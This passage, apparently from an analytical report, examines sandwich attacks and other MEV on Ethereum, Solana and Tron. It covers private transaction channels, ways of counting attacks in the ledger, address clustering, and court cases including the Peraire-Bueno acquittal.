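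Some validators had far more attacks in their blocks than others, which suggests that they were leaking trades or helping the bots. This pattern faded as organisations on Solana cut off support for the validators they blamed. The victims are now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. One of them, Axiom, accounted for 41.4% of victims in the second quarter of 2025. Nearly all of its sandwiched trades carried a setting meant to prevent front-running, but the setting works on only one of the routes a trade can take to a validator. The study couldn't establish whether the apps leak trades or attract people who trade easily exploited tokens.

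Monad, a newer blockchain that also sends trades straight to upcoming validators, had no persistent sandwich bots in its first seven months. Whether such bots persist depends on who receives the trades and whether the recipients have a reason to pass them on, as well as on whether there is a public mempool.

Hidden trades can also encourage spam. *Open vs. Sealed* cites research on layer-2 networks in which more than 80% of failed transactions were trades aimed at the busiest pools. Bots sent duplicate transactions to get ahead and rarely raised their fees. Low fees may explain this as much as secrecy does, since a failed transaction on these networks costs very little. Arbitrum has tried to reduce the problem with Timeboost, a sealed auction for faster access to the sequencer in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

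### Hints and refunds

A trader who hides an order completely may give up money. In the pool from the earlier example, a 10 ETH purchase leaves up to 0.099 ETH for whoever trades the price back into line afterwards. MEV-Share, a service from Flashbots, lets bots bid for such opportunities and returns part of the proceeds to the trader.

The trader sends an order privately and chooses how much to reveal as "hints", which might include the pool but not the amount. Searchers use the hints to bid for the right to trade immediately after the order, or "back-run" it. The service rejects any attempt to trade ahead of the order. It then sends the order and the best acceptable bid to builders, and the trader gets a refund if the back-run makes money. If the winning bot paid 0.08 ETH and half of that went to the trader, the purchase would cost 0.04 ETH less.

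The hints must help back-runners without helping anyone attack the order. This is difficult because knowing only the smallest size an order could be is enough to guarantee a profit from sandwiching it (Lin et al.).

Other services limit disclosure differently. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and removes details such as the slippage tolerance. Blink shows approved searchers the whole order and relies on them not to misuse it.

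Sending the same order to two of these services can undo their protection. MEV-Share identifies each order by a scrambled version of its transaction number, while MEVBlocker publishes the real transaction numbers mixed with decoys. A bot that follows both can scramble MEVBlocker's numbers the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the order is real and lets the bot combine the details from both services.

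Heimbach and colleagues found 62.7% of the victims of private sandwich attacks on Ethereum in the records of at least one such service. Of these victims, 28.3% had used both MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, and Blink's approved searchers had seen the full orders of 62.2%. The overlap plausibly explains how one operator could attack trades that never entered the public mempool, but it doesn't prove that the operator got the orders from these services.

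Many of these victims had little to gain from revealing anything, because the researchers found no profitable back-run, and so no possible refund, for 62% of those they could test. The share is probably lower for traders in general, since sandwich bots do best where nobody else is trading against the order. A service could still avoid many such attacks by keeping an order secret whenever the token trades in only one pool.

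### Encrypted mempools

With an encrypted mempool, traders would not have to trust a builder. They would encrypt each order before sending it, and the network would fix the order's place in the block before anyone could read it. In the usual design, a group of operators each hold part of the key and can decrypt the orders only by working together. Builders would then be unable to copy or front-run the orders while arranging the block.

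If enough key holders secretly combined their parts of the key early, they could still read the orders, and the finished ledger wouldn't show it.

Encryption also can't protect an order before the trader's app encrypts it, or hide a pattern like that of the three wallets on Base. Heimbach and colleagues warn that encryption could delay back-running, which would slow price corrections and reduce traders' refunds. An alternative is to let searchers' programs read orders inside secure hardware that limits what the programs can pass on. This keeps the refunds but requires people to trust the hardware.

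### What outsiders can no longer check

Private channels on Ethereum have protected most of the traders who use them, and bots that use them no longer pay for losing bids. But traders now have to rely on a few companies that outsiders can't easily monitor.

Researchers can still use the finished ledger to check for some abuses. Weintraub and colleagues found two accounts, one with 121 private sandwich attacks and the other with 30, that had each used only one miner. They concluded that the mining pools F2Pool and Flexpool were probably carrying out the attacks themselves. Heimbach and colleagues similarly compared builders between November 2025 and April 2026. They found that no builder had a clearly excessive share of the attacks on private trades, which is reassuring because builders can read all the private orders they receive.

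Finding out how an attacker learned of a trade is harder. Blink has no public records, so Heimbach and colleagues used internal BuilderNet data supplied by Flashbots, where one of them works. Weintraub and colleagues had tried unsuccessfully to contact Flashbots to study its pending transactions directly. Independent researchers can investigate these channels thoroughly only if the companies running them cooperate.

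Ordinary users have lost information too. Blocknative's *From Public To Private Transactions In Ethereum* points out that when most of a block's space goes to private transactions, the public mempool is a poor guide to how much a sender needs to pay. Senders may then offer too little and have to wait, or overpay.

It is also hard to tell whether anyone is deliberately keeping transactions out of blocks. ethPandaOps' *Proposer Mempool Omissions on Mainnet* (2026) lists several innocent reasons why a transaction in the public mempool might miss the next block. The block's producer may not have received it, its fee may be too low, it may depend on an earlier transaction, or the block may be full. MEV-Boost makes it harder to assign responsibility, because the validator that proposes a block has usually let a builder choose its contents. If a transaction was sent privately, outsiders may have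 no record that it was ever waiting.

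## Did the bots that everyone could see stop? Counts from the finished ledger

Even when a bot hides its pending trades, its completed trades appear in the public ledger, so anyone can count how often bots attacked other traders and check whether the attacks stopped. On Ethereum, sandwich attacks on public trades became less common from late 2024. But traders were also hiding more of their orders, which left bots fewer to attack, and bots kept attacking the orders they could still see.

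### Recognising an attack in a finished block

Some kinds of MEV are easy to find in a finished block. Lending contracts log each liquidation. An arbitrage trade between decentralised exchanges is usually a single transaction that swaps one token for others and back, ending with more of the first token than it started with. Sandwich attacks are harder to recognise because they involve several transactions, and the victim's trade looks like any other.

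Ferreira Torres, Camino and State (2021), in *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest*, searched Ethereum's first 11.3 million blocks, from July 2015 to November 2020. Whenever a token changes hands, its contract logs the sender, the recipient and the amount. The researchers counted three of these transfers in one block as a sandwich if they met six conditions:

- The exchange sends tokens to the attacker and to the victim, and later receives tokens back from the attacker.
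- The attacker sells the same number of tokens that it bought, to within 1%.
- All three transfers involve the same token.
- Each transfer belongs to a different transaction.
- The attacker's purchase comes before the victim's trade in the block, and its sale comes after.
- The attacker pays a higher gas price than the victim for the purchase, and no more than the victim for the sale.

The search found 196,691 sandwiches, with a median profit of $24 and a mean of $65. It also found 2,983 cases in which a bot copied someone's transaction and got the copy executed first, and about 50 in which a bot filled blocks to keep other people's transactions out. One operator made 2,249 of the copies and earned more than $4.1 million from them, over a fifth of the $18.41 million that all the attackers made.

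The researchers checked 100 of the sandwiches by hand and found no false positives. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 5,900 sandwiches. But the rule probably misses more attacks than it wrongly includes, because it finds only those that one account completes within one block. The one-block limit hardly matters for attacks on Ethereum's public trades, since Heimbach and colleagues found that only 0.2% of them spanned more than one block. On Solana, 96% of attacks did so between October 2025 and June 2026.

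The gas price condition has also aged badly, because it misses bots that pay for their place with a transfer inside the trade.

Heimbach and colleagues left out the gas price condition and also counted attacks that ran over several blocks. To remove accidental matches, they required each bot to meet certain minimums. Without the profit requirement, they would have counted 144 bots on the network Base instead of four.

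### Why the totals disagree

Besides running the replay experiments, Qin and colleagues calculated that bots had actually made $540.54 million from sandwich attacks, liquidations and arbitrage over 32 months. That is about 29 times the total found by Ferreira Torres and colleagues, whose search left out arbitrage and liquidations and stopped more than eight months earlier. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), $277 million of the $540.54 million came from arbitrage, or about $240 a trade.

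Later studies use other periods and definitions. Chi and colleagues, whose recount Mancino and Sevim cite, tried to correct rules that had overcounted or undercounted. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) analyses arbitrage trades from 2023. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates what bots made by trading between decentralised and centralised exchanges.

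| Study | Period | What it counts | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira Torres and colleagues | July 2015 to November 2020 | Profit from front-running | 18.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | December 2018 to August 2021 | Sandwiches, liquidations and arbitrage | 540.5 |
| Chi and colleagues | Up to September 2022 | Sandwiches and arbitrage | About 675 |
| Sarenche and Liu | 2023 | Revenue from arbitrage | 37.8 |
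| Sarenche and Liu | 2023 | Profit from the same trades | 8.9 |
| Wu and colleagues | August 2023 to March 2025 | Arbitrage with private exchanges | 233.8 |
| Heimbach and colleagues | July 2023 to June 2026 | Sandwiches on Solana, before fees | 383.4 |

The figures in the last column don't show a trend because they measure different things. The two figures for 2023 come from the same trades but differ by a factor of four, because one is what the bots took in and the other is what they kept. Victims' losses are a third quantity. For attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, Mancino and Rezzoli put these losses at $409,237 and the attackers' profits at $293,786.

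Counts of attacks vary as much as the dollar totals. Heimbach and colleagues' figure of 1.79 million sandwiches on Ethereum's public trades counts only sandwiches by bots that devoted at least 25% of their trades to sandwiching. The count would be 2.74 million with a threshold of 10%, 0.76 million with 33%, and 0.47 million with 60%. Nearly all of the drop between 25% and 33% comes from one bot, which made 985,291 sandwiches and devoted 29.3% of its trades to them.

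A bot can also surround two victims' trades in different pools with a single pair of transactions. Heimbach and colleagues count this as two attacks, but counting it as one might also be reasonable.

Attacks on private trades are even harder to count. Mancino and Rezzoli began with 19,813 private trades from the last two months of 2024 that the data service ZeroMEV had labelled as sandwich victims. Only 3,126 passed their checks, which required the same attacker to have traded before and after the victim. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks in the same months, and explain that the public archive of the mempool had outages, so some trades looked private only because the archive had missed them.

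A fair test of deterrence has to count one kind of attack by the same rule throughout, and compare that count with the number of trades bots could have attacked.

### Fewer attacks and fewer targets

Heimbach and colleagues found that the daily number of sandwiches on Ethereum's public trades dropped sharply starting in late 2024. The ZeroMEV labels also show a steep fall around then, from 86,906 public victims in November 2024 to 50,980 in December.

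The most obvious cause is the move to private channels. The public share of trades fell from 60% to less than 20% over three years, which alone would have removed two thirds of the bots' targets if the total number of trades had stayed the same.

Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 users for 60 days after their first recorded sandwich attack, and 37.2% of them began using private channels. The share rose with each further attack and passed 54% by the seventh. Those who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't, so bigger losses don't seem to explain who switched. The study doesn't compare these users with similar ones who hadn't been attacked, and some would probably have switched anyway, since private trading was becoming more common.

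Visibility did change the victims' behavior. They protected themselves, which left the bots with fewer people to take money from.

A shortage of targets can explain only part of the decline. Public trades fell by 19% between November and December 2024, but the share of them that bots sandwiched also fell, from 4.3% to 3.1%. That share may have fallen because of restraint, smaller orders, tighter slippage tolerances or higher network fees, and two months of data aren't enough to tell which.

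The counting rule may also exaggerate the longer decline. If a bot mixes its sandwiches with enough other trading, it falls below the 25% threshold and none of its attacks are counted. The total would therefore fall if bots became less specialised, even if they attacked just as often.

The way bots responded to new targets, such as the private trades exposed in discarded blocks, is better evidence that they were not holding back. Until early 2025, nearly all the exposed trades that bots later sandwiched had also reappeared in the public mempool, where any bot could find them. After that, as the supply of older victims ran down, some bots also began attacking trades that had been visible only in the discarded block. Heimbach and colleagues think these bots specialise in watching for such blocks, and one of them attacked 55% of these victims.

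Attacks on private trades also increased, from 1,103 in November 2025 to 6,139 in April 2026, before falling again. All of them came from the group of bots that probably belonged to one operator. The group's contracts mostly ran one at a time, and each new one took over within a week of the last. The researchers linked the contracts by comparing their compiled code and tracing the accounts that had created and funded them. This evidence was public, but that did not stop the operator from deploying new contracts.

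The bots hid their pending trades when visibility cost them money. In the last two months of 2024, 99% of the front-running transactions that ZeroMEV labelled went through private channels, while 87% of the victims' trades were public. The attackers made much less effort to disguise their completed trades. On Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues found no large-scale use of the separate accounts or split trades that can hide a sandwich attack from researchers.

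### The most closely watched bot

Public attention did not stop the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth, though it was a good candidate for deterrence. It had a recognisable name, and from 2023 anyone could follow its trades. By one estimate, it carried out about 70% of Ethereum's sandwich attacks from November 2024 to October 2025. The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* repeated the figure in June 2026, when the bot lost money to another attacker's trap.

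The exact share depends on the counting rule. The largest bot in Heimbach and colleagues' public count made 55% of the attacks over three years. They identify it only by its contract address, and an operator can use several contracts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both show that one operator could dominate the business for years while its activity was public.

The bot also attacked some private trades. Mancino and Rezzoli found that one address, 0xae2f…ae13, made 1,901 front-running transactions against private trades in late 2024, nearly 65% of the total. That address is registered to the name jaredfromsubway.eth. Some of those trades may have been public, because the archive had outages.

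Being well known seems to have harmed the bot very little. Traders could complain about it or move to private channels, but they couldn't stop it from trading. Builders could have refused its bundles, but its business was valuable to them.

### A few operators and thin margins

Sandwich attacks overall are also concentrated. Heimbach and colleagues found 195 bots attacking Ethereum's public trades, and the ten largest made 84% of the attacks. The true concentration may be even higher, because one owner can run several bots.

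The blockchain Tron, for example, has a public mempool but processes transactions in order of arrival, so a bot can't buy an earlier place. Tron has said that this blocks around 98% of front-running and that the remaining attempts mostly fail. But Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwiches there between August 2024 and June 2026, made by 12 bots with success rates of 74% to 96%. The bots were probably seeing orders early and racing them to the block's producer.

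Nine of the 12 received their first funds from the same wallet. Four of the nine also had addresses that began with the same characters, which would happen by chance about once in 300 trillion tries. No two of the nine ever attacked the same pool, almost certainly because a single operator ran them all and was avoiding competition with itself. Without the funding records, they could look like nine rivals that had tacitly agreed to divide up the market.

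Arbitrage has more participants, and competition has cut their profits harder. Sarenche and Liu's data cover 577,264 arbitrage trades by 855 contracts in 2023. They separate the contracts that traded most often from those that made the most per trade:

| | Busiest contracts | Most selective contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | 88 | 74 |
| Number of trades | 510,620 | 3,323 |
| Average profit per trade | $12.79 | $374.74 |
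| Share of all arbitrage profit | 74% | 14% |
| Median share of revenue kept by the top earners | 18% | 71% |
| Median share of revenue kept by the lowest earners | 1% | 36% |

The busiest contracts probably faced more rivals for each trade and had to give up most of their revenue to win. This is the clearest sign of discipline in the counts, but only in the sense that rivals competed the profit away. The public ledger may not have caused that competition, since bots can find the same price differences without studying each other's past trades.

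Sarenche and Liu point out that the ledger contains only the winning trades. A contract that kept 18% of its revenue may have spent part of that 18% on searches and servers for opportunities it lost, so the real margins are thinner than these figures.

Sandwich bots' profit margins have varied widely. In the three years to June 2026, fees took 10% of their gross profit on Solana, 29% on Tron, and 59% for attacks on private trades on Ethereum. Even these hidden attacks were becoming more profitable per dollar taken. Fees took 86% of gross profit for the main bot of late 2024 but 37% for the largest one active in 2026, probably because Ethereum's fees had fallen.

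### Where exposure led to exclusion

On Solana, being seen had consequences for validators but not for the bots. Solana's validators take turns producing blocks, and those with more tokens staked with them get more turns. Many of these tokens belong to other people or organisations, which delegate them to validators they want to support. A validator that loses these delegated tokens produces fewer blocks and earns less.

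The ledger records which validator produced each block, so researchers can compare the count of sandwiches in one validator's blocks with the count in the blocks just before and after. If the validator's blocks contain far more, ordinary changes in the market are unlikely to be the reason. While Jito offered its feed of pending transactions, the ten most over-represented validators produced 15.7% of blocks, but those blocks contained 26.4% of the sandwiches.

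Three organisations withdrew support from validators they blamed for helping with the attacks. The Solana Foundation removed some from its delegation programme in June 2024. Marinade, which distributes other people's stake among validators, blocked some in February 2025. Jito's stake pool removed 15 more that October. Heimbach and colleagues' counts for each period allow a rough before-and-after comparison. They call a validator over-represented if its blocks contain more than 1.5 times the expected number of attacks.

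| Period starting | What had just changed | Attacks a day | Share of attacks in over-represented validators' blocks | Share of attacks running over several blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Start of the study, with Jito's feed open | 9,000 | 50% | 39% |
| March 2024 | Jito closed its feed | 28,000 | 7% | 13% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removed validators | 46,000 | 16% | 15% |
| February 2025 | Marinade blocked validators | 26,000 | 9% | 79% |
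| October 2025 | Jito's stake pool removed validators | 20,000 | 2% | 96% |

The removals probably disciplined the validators. The number of over-represented validators fell from 172 in the period after the Foundation acted to eight in the last period. But the largest single drop in their share of attacks came earlier, when Jito closed its feed to everyone, which didn't require identifying a culprit.

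The bots were much less affected. Attacks increased after the Foundation's removals, and there were still about 20,000 a day at the end. The removals by Marinade and Jito may have contributed to the falls in 2025, but trading on Solana was changing at the same time and the study has no comparison group. The number of bot wallets grew from 287 in the period before the Foundation acted to 3,115 in the last period.

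Bots also changed how they attacked. They had usually placed their trades directly around the victim's in one block, but by late 2025 nearly all were spreading the attack over several blocks. Some disguised their trades in ways that would defeat a simple detection rule. In one case, a wallet bought a token and passed all of it to another wallet in the same transaction. The second wallet sold the tokens two blocks later, after the victim had bought. In another case, the bot sold exactly half its tokens in each of two transactions, so neither sale matched the purchase. By mid-2026, about 6% of Solana's sandwiches split the buying or selling like this.

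The researchers think the operators of these bots were trying to avoid detection. If so, the public record led them to make the bots harder to recognise but did not deter them from attacking.

The exclusions worked on validators because each one had a lasting identity and depended on a benefit that someone else could withdraw. The Foundation and the stake pools controlled where the stake went and could act on a statistical pattern, without proving a crime or finding out who owned a bot. Flashbots had similar power over miners when it could ban them from its private channel for breaking up a searcher's bundle.

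Most sandwich bots lacked both features. An operator could abandon a wallet and start another at almost no cost. The bot jaredfromsubway.eth kept its name, but identifying it had little effect because the builders it dealt with profited from its business and were unwilling to act against it.

Solana's victims are now concentrated among users of trading apps, but the evidence against the apps is weaker than the evidence against validators was. From the second quarter of 2025, users of the app Axiom were at least 13 times as common among victims as among traders in general. That figure drops by about half if only attacks with a single victim are counted. Before punishing the apps, an organisation would have to establish that they were leaking their users' orders.

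### The half of the trade that isn't on the ledger

Any decline in the ledger's counts could also mean that bots had moved to a kind of trading the ledger records poorly. The most important candidate is arbitrage between a decentralised exchange and a private one, which *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes as the largest part of trading volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges.

In the pool from the earlier examples, the price is slightly too high after someone buys tokens with 10 ETH. A bot can then buy 9,901 tokens on a private exchange for 9.901 ETH and sell them to the pool for 10 ETH, making 0.099 ETH before fees. The ledger contains only the sale, so a reader can't tell whether the bot made a profit, or even whether it bought the tokens that day.

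Researchers therefore have to guess at the other half. They pick out trades that look like this kind of arbitrage and value the tokens at the private exchange's price around the time of the trade. This gives a reasonable estimate of the market price because prices on different exchanges tend to move together. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a finding that a shared pattern of buying and selling explains 80% of bitcoin's returns across 34 exchanges.

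But small errors in the price cause large errors in the profit. If the bot in the example had paid 0.2% more for its tokens, it would have made 0.079 ETH instead of 0.099, or 20% less. The bot also takes a risk that the ledger doesn't show. It can trade on the private exchange almost immediately, but its trade on the public ledger has to wait for a block and may never get into one. If that trade fails, the bot still holds the tokens, and their price may have moved.

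Wu and colleagues' estimate is therefore much less certain than a count of transfers on the ledger, and it may well be too low. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) models how prices on the two kinds of exchange drift and jump apart. For one large pool on Uniswap, the model predicts slightly more arbitrage than researchers had measured. The paper suggests that the usual detection rules may be too strict and miss genuine arbitrage trades. The model could also be overestimating, and one pool isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

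Concentration is easier to establish than profit because it depends mainly on which addresses made the trades. Sarenche and Liu cite a 2024 study by Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib in which eleven searchers accounted for more than 80% of the volume, and the top two for 49.2%. *Second Thoughts* reports a later finding that three searchers captured three quarters of both volume and value. Wu and colleagues found that the three dominant searchers had ties to leading builders, and that exclusive deals between searchers and builders were increasing concentration.

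These are some of the most successful trading bots on Ethereum, and their earnings are the least visible in the public record. Checking them would require the trading records of the private exchanges, which usually also know their customers' names.

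## Investigators and courts: what the permanent record could prove

Investigators can usually work out from the ledger what an attacker did, often within hours. Identifying the attacker takes longer and normally depends on records that private companies hold. In court, prosecutors also need evidence of intent and a rule that the attacker broke, and the ledger provides neither. In the two best-known US criminal cases about outwitting automated trading systems, the defendants didn't deny making the trades but argued that they were legal, and judges threw out the fraud charges.

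### Reconstructing a theft

An investigator usually starts with one suspicious transaction. Adding up its token transfers shows which addresses gained and which lost. The investigator then reruns the transaction unchanged, as in the replay experiments. The rerun shows every call between contracts, in order, and the balances after each step. If the source code is public, the investigator can match each step to a line of it. Otherwise, someone has to work backwards from the compiled code.

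The theft of about $197 million from the lending service Euler in March 2023 is a good example of what this produces. In one transaction, the attacker took out a flash loan of 30 million DAI, a dollar-linked token, and deposited 20 million of it. Euler let users borrow against a deposit and redeposit the loan in a single step, so the attacker quickly built up deposits and debts of hundreds of millions. The attacker then donated about 100 million DAI of the deposits to Euler's reserves, leaving the account owing more than it held. The attacker's second contract liquidated the account, collected the discount that Euler gave to liquidators, and withdrew 38.9 million DAI. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had about 8.9 million DAI left.

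These steps show the fault in Euler's contract, which should have refused a donation that made the donor insolvent but didn't check for this. Anyone who doubts this account can rerun the transaction, but that won't show whether the attacker worked alone or how the attacker found the missing check.

### The time between the first trace and the loss

Some of the evidence is public before the theft, because attackers often create their contract before they use it. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, call this gap the rescue time frame and found it in 103 attacks, or 56%. The longest gap, before the attack on the service Formation.Fi, lasted about 25 days.

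Most defenders would have had far less time. The average gap was about an hour for attacks on the financial services' own contracts, with a spread of 4.1 hours, so a few very long gaps probably account for much of that average.

During the gap, a defender has to work out what the new contract does and whom it targets. *LookAhead* (2024) examined 375 attack contracts and found that 202 (53.9%) had exposed the victim's address before the attack. An earlier study using the same method found 79.49%. Attackers may have started hiding their targets, although the two studies looked at different sets of attacks.

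Attackers can also avoid giving any warning by doing everything in one transaction, as in the Unizen and WOO thefts. Zhou and colleagues suggested that many attackers hadn't done this because no tool could yet analyse a new contract in time to stop them. Shou and colleagues have since built such a tool, BACKRUNNER, which gives attackers a reason to use a single transaction.

### From an address to a name

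To find out who was responsible, investigators first try to identify which addresses belong to the same person. The oldest methods come from Bitcoin, where one payment can draw on several addresses. As *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) explains, analysts assume that a single person controls all of them. They also look for the change from a payment. Someone who holds 1 bitcoin at an address and pays 0.3 will normally send the other 0.7 to a new address of their own, so analysts can often add that address to the group. Both assumptions can fail, for example when several people combine their payments in one transaction.

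These methods don't work well on Ethereum, where each transaction has one sending account and produces no change. *Behavior-aware Account De-anonymization on Ethereum Interaction Graph* (2022) describes three alternatives that another researcher proposed. One looks for people who use many addresses to claim free tokens from the same distribution. Another uses token approvals, since people sometimes give one of their own addresses permission to spend tokens held at another. The third uses the addresses at which exchanges receive customers' deposits.

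*Tutela* (2022), which presents a free tool for checking how private an Ethereum address is, explains the third method. An exchange typically creates a separate deposit address for each customer and forwards whatever arrives to one of its main wallets. Analysts know many of the main wallets but not the deposit addresses, so they search for addresses that receive a transfer and soon afterward send almost the same amount to a known main wallet.

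Suppose address A sends 5 ETH to an unknown address X, and 20 minutes later X sends 4.999 ETH to an exchange's main wallet. X is probably a deposit address, and the missing 0.001 ETH probably paid for the second transfer. If address B sends 2 ETH to X a month later, A and B probably have the same owner. Allowing a longer delay or a bigger difference in amount will find more deposit addresses, but also more false ones. *Tutela* treats this as the only source of uncertainty, which seems too optimistic because B's owner might have paid a debt straight into A's exchange account.

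Even a perfect grouping of addresses doesn't include the owner's name. According to *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization*, the most useful finding about a group is usually that it has dealt with an exchange, because the police can then ask the exchange for the customer's details. A trader who lost a few dollars to a sandwich attack may be able to trace the bot's money to the same exchange, but normally can't make the exchange reveal whose account it is.

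Criminals therefore try to break the trail before their funds reach an exchange. Tornado Cash, for example, takes deposits in fixed amounts and lets users withdraw the same amount to a different address. If a hundred people have each deposited 10 ETH, the ledger doesn't show which deposit a withdrawal came from.

Some Tornado Cash users made mistakes, though. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) analyses the service's records on three blockchains up to August 2024. Its first test looks for addresses that made both a deposit and a withdrawal, which identifies users who forgot to switch addresses or didn't bother. Because the ledger is permanent, one such mistake can expose a person years later, through methods that didn't exist when the person made it.

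### Traceable money and recovered money

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that thieves took more than $3.4 billion between January and early December 2025. Almost half of that was stolen from the exchange Bybit in a single theft in February. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that 68.57% of the money was still traceable, 27.59% could no longer be traced and 3.84% was frozen. The frozen share was about $54 million of the $1.4 billion stolen.

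Investigators in the Bybit case had a culprit and could still follow most of the money, but they couldn't arrest anyone in North Korea or make the thieves return it. The results of other cases vary widely:

| Case | Millions of dollars taken | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nomad bridge, 2022 | 190 | More than 30 million returned |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | 110 | 67 million returned |
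| Euler, 2023 | 197 | Nearly all returned |
| Bybit, 2025 | About 1,400 | 3.84% frozen after two months |
| Sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth, 2026 | 7.5 | Nothing recovered |

Analysts could follow at least some of the money in every case, so tracing alone can't explain these differences. The people who returned large sums were willing to negotiate.

Euler's team wrote to its attacker in messages attached to Ethereum transactions, which anyone could read. It offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the stolen funds. When the attacker didn't accept, the team offered a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. The attacker apologised and returned nearly everything within about three weeks of the theft.

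The public record didn't prevent the Euler theft, but Euler's recovery is one of the better signs that such a record can restrain someone. It is hard to spend $197 million while so many people are watching the accounts. The attacker may also have feared arrest or felt guilty, and the messages don't show which mattered most.

TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Avraham Eisenberg, the trader who took the money from Mango Markets, returned $67 million in a settlement with the platform's token holders. That was about 61% of the total. He also said publicly that he had been involved and that his actions were legal, so investigators didn't have to trace his identity. The settlement didn't bind US prosecutors, who charged him anyway.

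### The brothers who trapped sandwich bots

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in April 2023. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that they first set up 16 Ethereum validators with 529.5 ETH, then worth about $880,000. Each validator requires a stake of 32 ETH. The brothers then had to wait for the network to choose one of their validators to propose a block.

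*Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises the judge's account of what the brothers did next. As bait, they sent out eight transactions that looked like easy targets for a sandwich attack. The bots responded by sandwiching the brothers' purchases in bundles, which they sent to a builder.

The bots relied on the builder to keep their bundles intact and on the relay to hide the block's contents until the validator had signed the block's header. The brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The Ultrasound relay didn't check those fields and released the contents. The brothers could then take the bots' purchases out of their bundles and put their own trades after those purchases. DL News reports that the brothers replaced their bait purchases with sales.

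An example with a small pool shows why this cost the bots so much. Suppose the pool holds 1 ETH and 1,000 tokens and charges no fee, and the bait is an order to spend 10 ETH at almost any price. A bot spends 99 ETH and receives 990 tokens, which leaves 100 ETH and 10 tokens in the pool. If the bait order executes next, the bot can sell its tokens for about 109 ETH and gain nearly the full 10 ETH.

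But if the brothers already own 990 tokens and sell them instead of buying, the pool pays them 99 ETH, the same amount the bot put in. The bot still has its 990 tokens, but the pool would now pay only about half an ETH for them. In one example that prosecutors presented at the trial, Chowdhary writes, a bot swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

The finished ledger contains these purchases and sales, but not the bundles that the bots had intended or the header that the relay accepted, so prosecutors needed other records for those. They also used documents and web searches to argue that the brothers had planned the scheme for months and tried to hide it afterward.

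### A hung jury

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024, in the first criminal case of its kind. That December, the brothers asked the court to dismiss the charges (*Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss*, 2024), but Judge Jessica Clarke let the case go to trial.

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. DL News reports that prosecutors pointed to two: the switch from purchases to sales, which they said deceived the bots, and the invalid signature that led the relay to release the block. They also argued that the brothers had broken the trust others place in an "honest validator", which is supposed to propose the block it has signed for.

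The defence replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about where they would appear in the block. It also described the market as a "bot-eat-bot" world in which the brothers' software had beaten rival bots. This argument was easier to make because the victims had lost their money while using bots to try to take money from other traders.

The trial lasted three weeks. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, and that Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes a note from the jurors: "Some cried. Many have not slept."

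### What counts as an honest validator

Outside groups joined the dispute over the word "honest". Coin Center (2025), which campaigns for the right to use and build cryptocurrency networks, filed a brief against the prosecutors' theory, arguing that "honest" has only a technical meaning on a blockchain. An honest validator follows the rules that the software can check, such as not approving two transactions that spend the same money, and nobody has to judge its motives. Everyone expects validators to make as much profit as those rules allow.

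Coin Center also pointed out that Ethereum had already punished the brothers' validator for signing two conflicting blocks. Any validator that does this automatically loses some of its stake, a penalty called slashing. Coin Center argued that adding a felony conviction would replace rules anyone can read with unwritten ones that prosecutors choose afterwards, and would scare people away from running validators. Ethereum had switched to its current system only about seven months before the scheme, so there had been little time for other standards to develop.

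The argument about fair warning is strong. People should be able to find out whether something is a crime before they do it, and Coin Center is right that Ethereum's software doesn't forbid taking advantage of another trader's bot.

The argument that slashing was punishment enough is much weaker. Even if the validator had lost its entire 32 ETH, that would have been about $53,000 at the price the brothers had paid, or 0.2% of $25 million, which is too little to deter most people. Coin Center also says that the brothers broke no consensus rule, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty for breaking one. Coin Center treats the penalty as a price that validators may choose to pay.

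Prosecutors also had a reasonable point about MEV-Boost. It works only if a validator proposes the block it signed for, although this isn't one of Ethereum's own rules. Its developers fixed the fault soon after the theft, which suggests they hadn't meant to allow what the brothers did but doesn't establish that it was fraud.

After the mistrial, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), another advocacy group, submitted a brief supporting an acquittal. Both groups represent people who want fewer legal risks in building and using these systems, and neither was a neutral expert.

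### The acquittal

Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026. She found that the zeroed fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", according to Chowdhary. The relay never read those fields, so false information in them could not have influenced it. She wrote that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but that this did not make it fraud. The money laundering charge depended on the fraud charges, so it failed too.

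She also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' trades. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she noted they had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She wrote that Ethereum was "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

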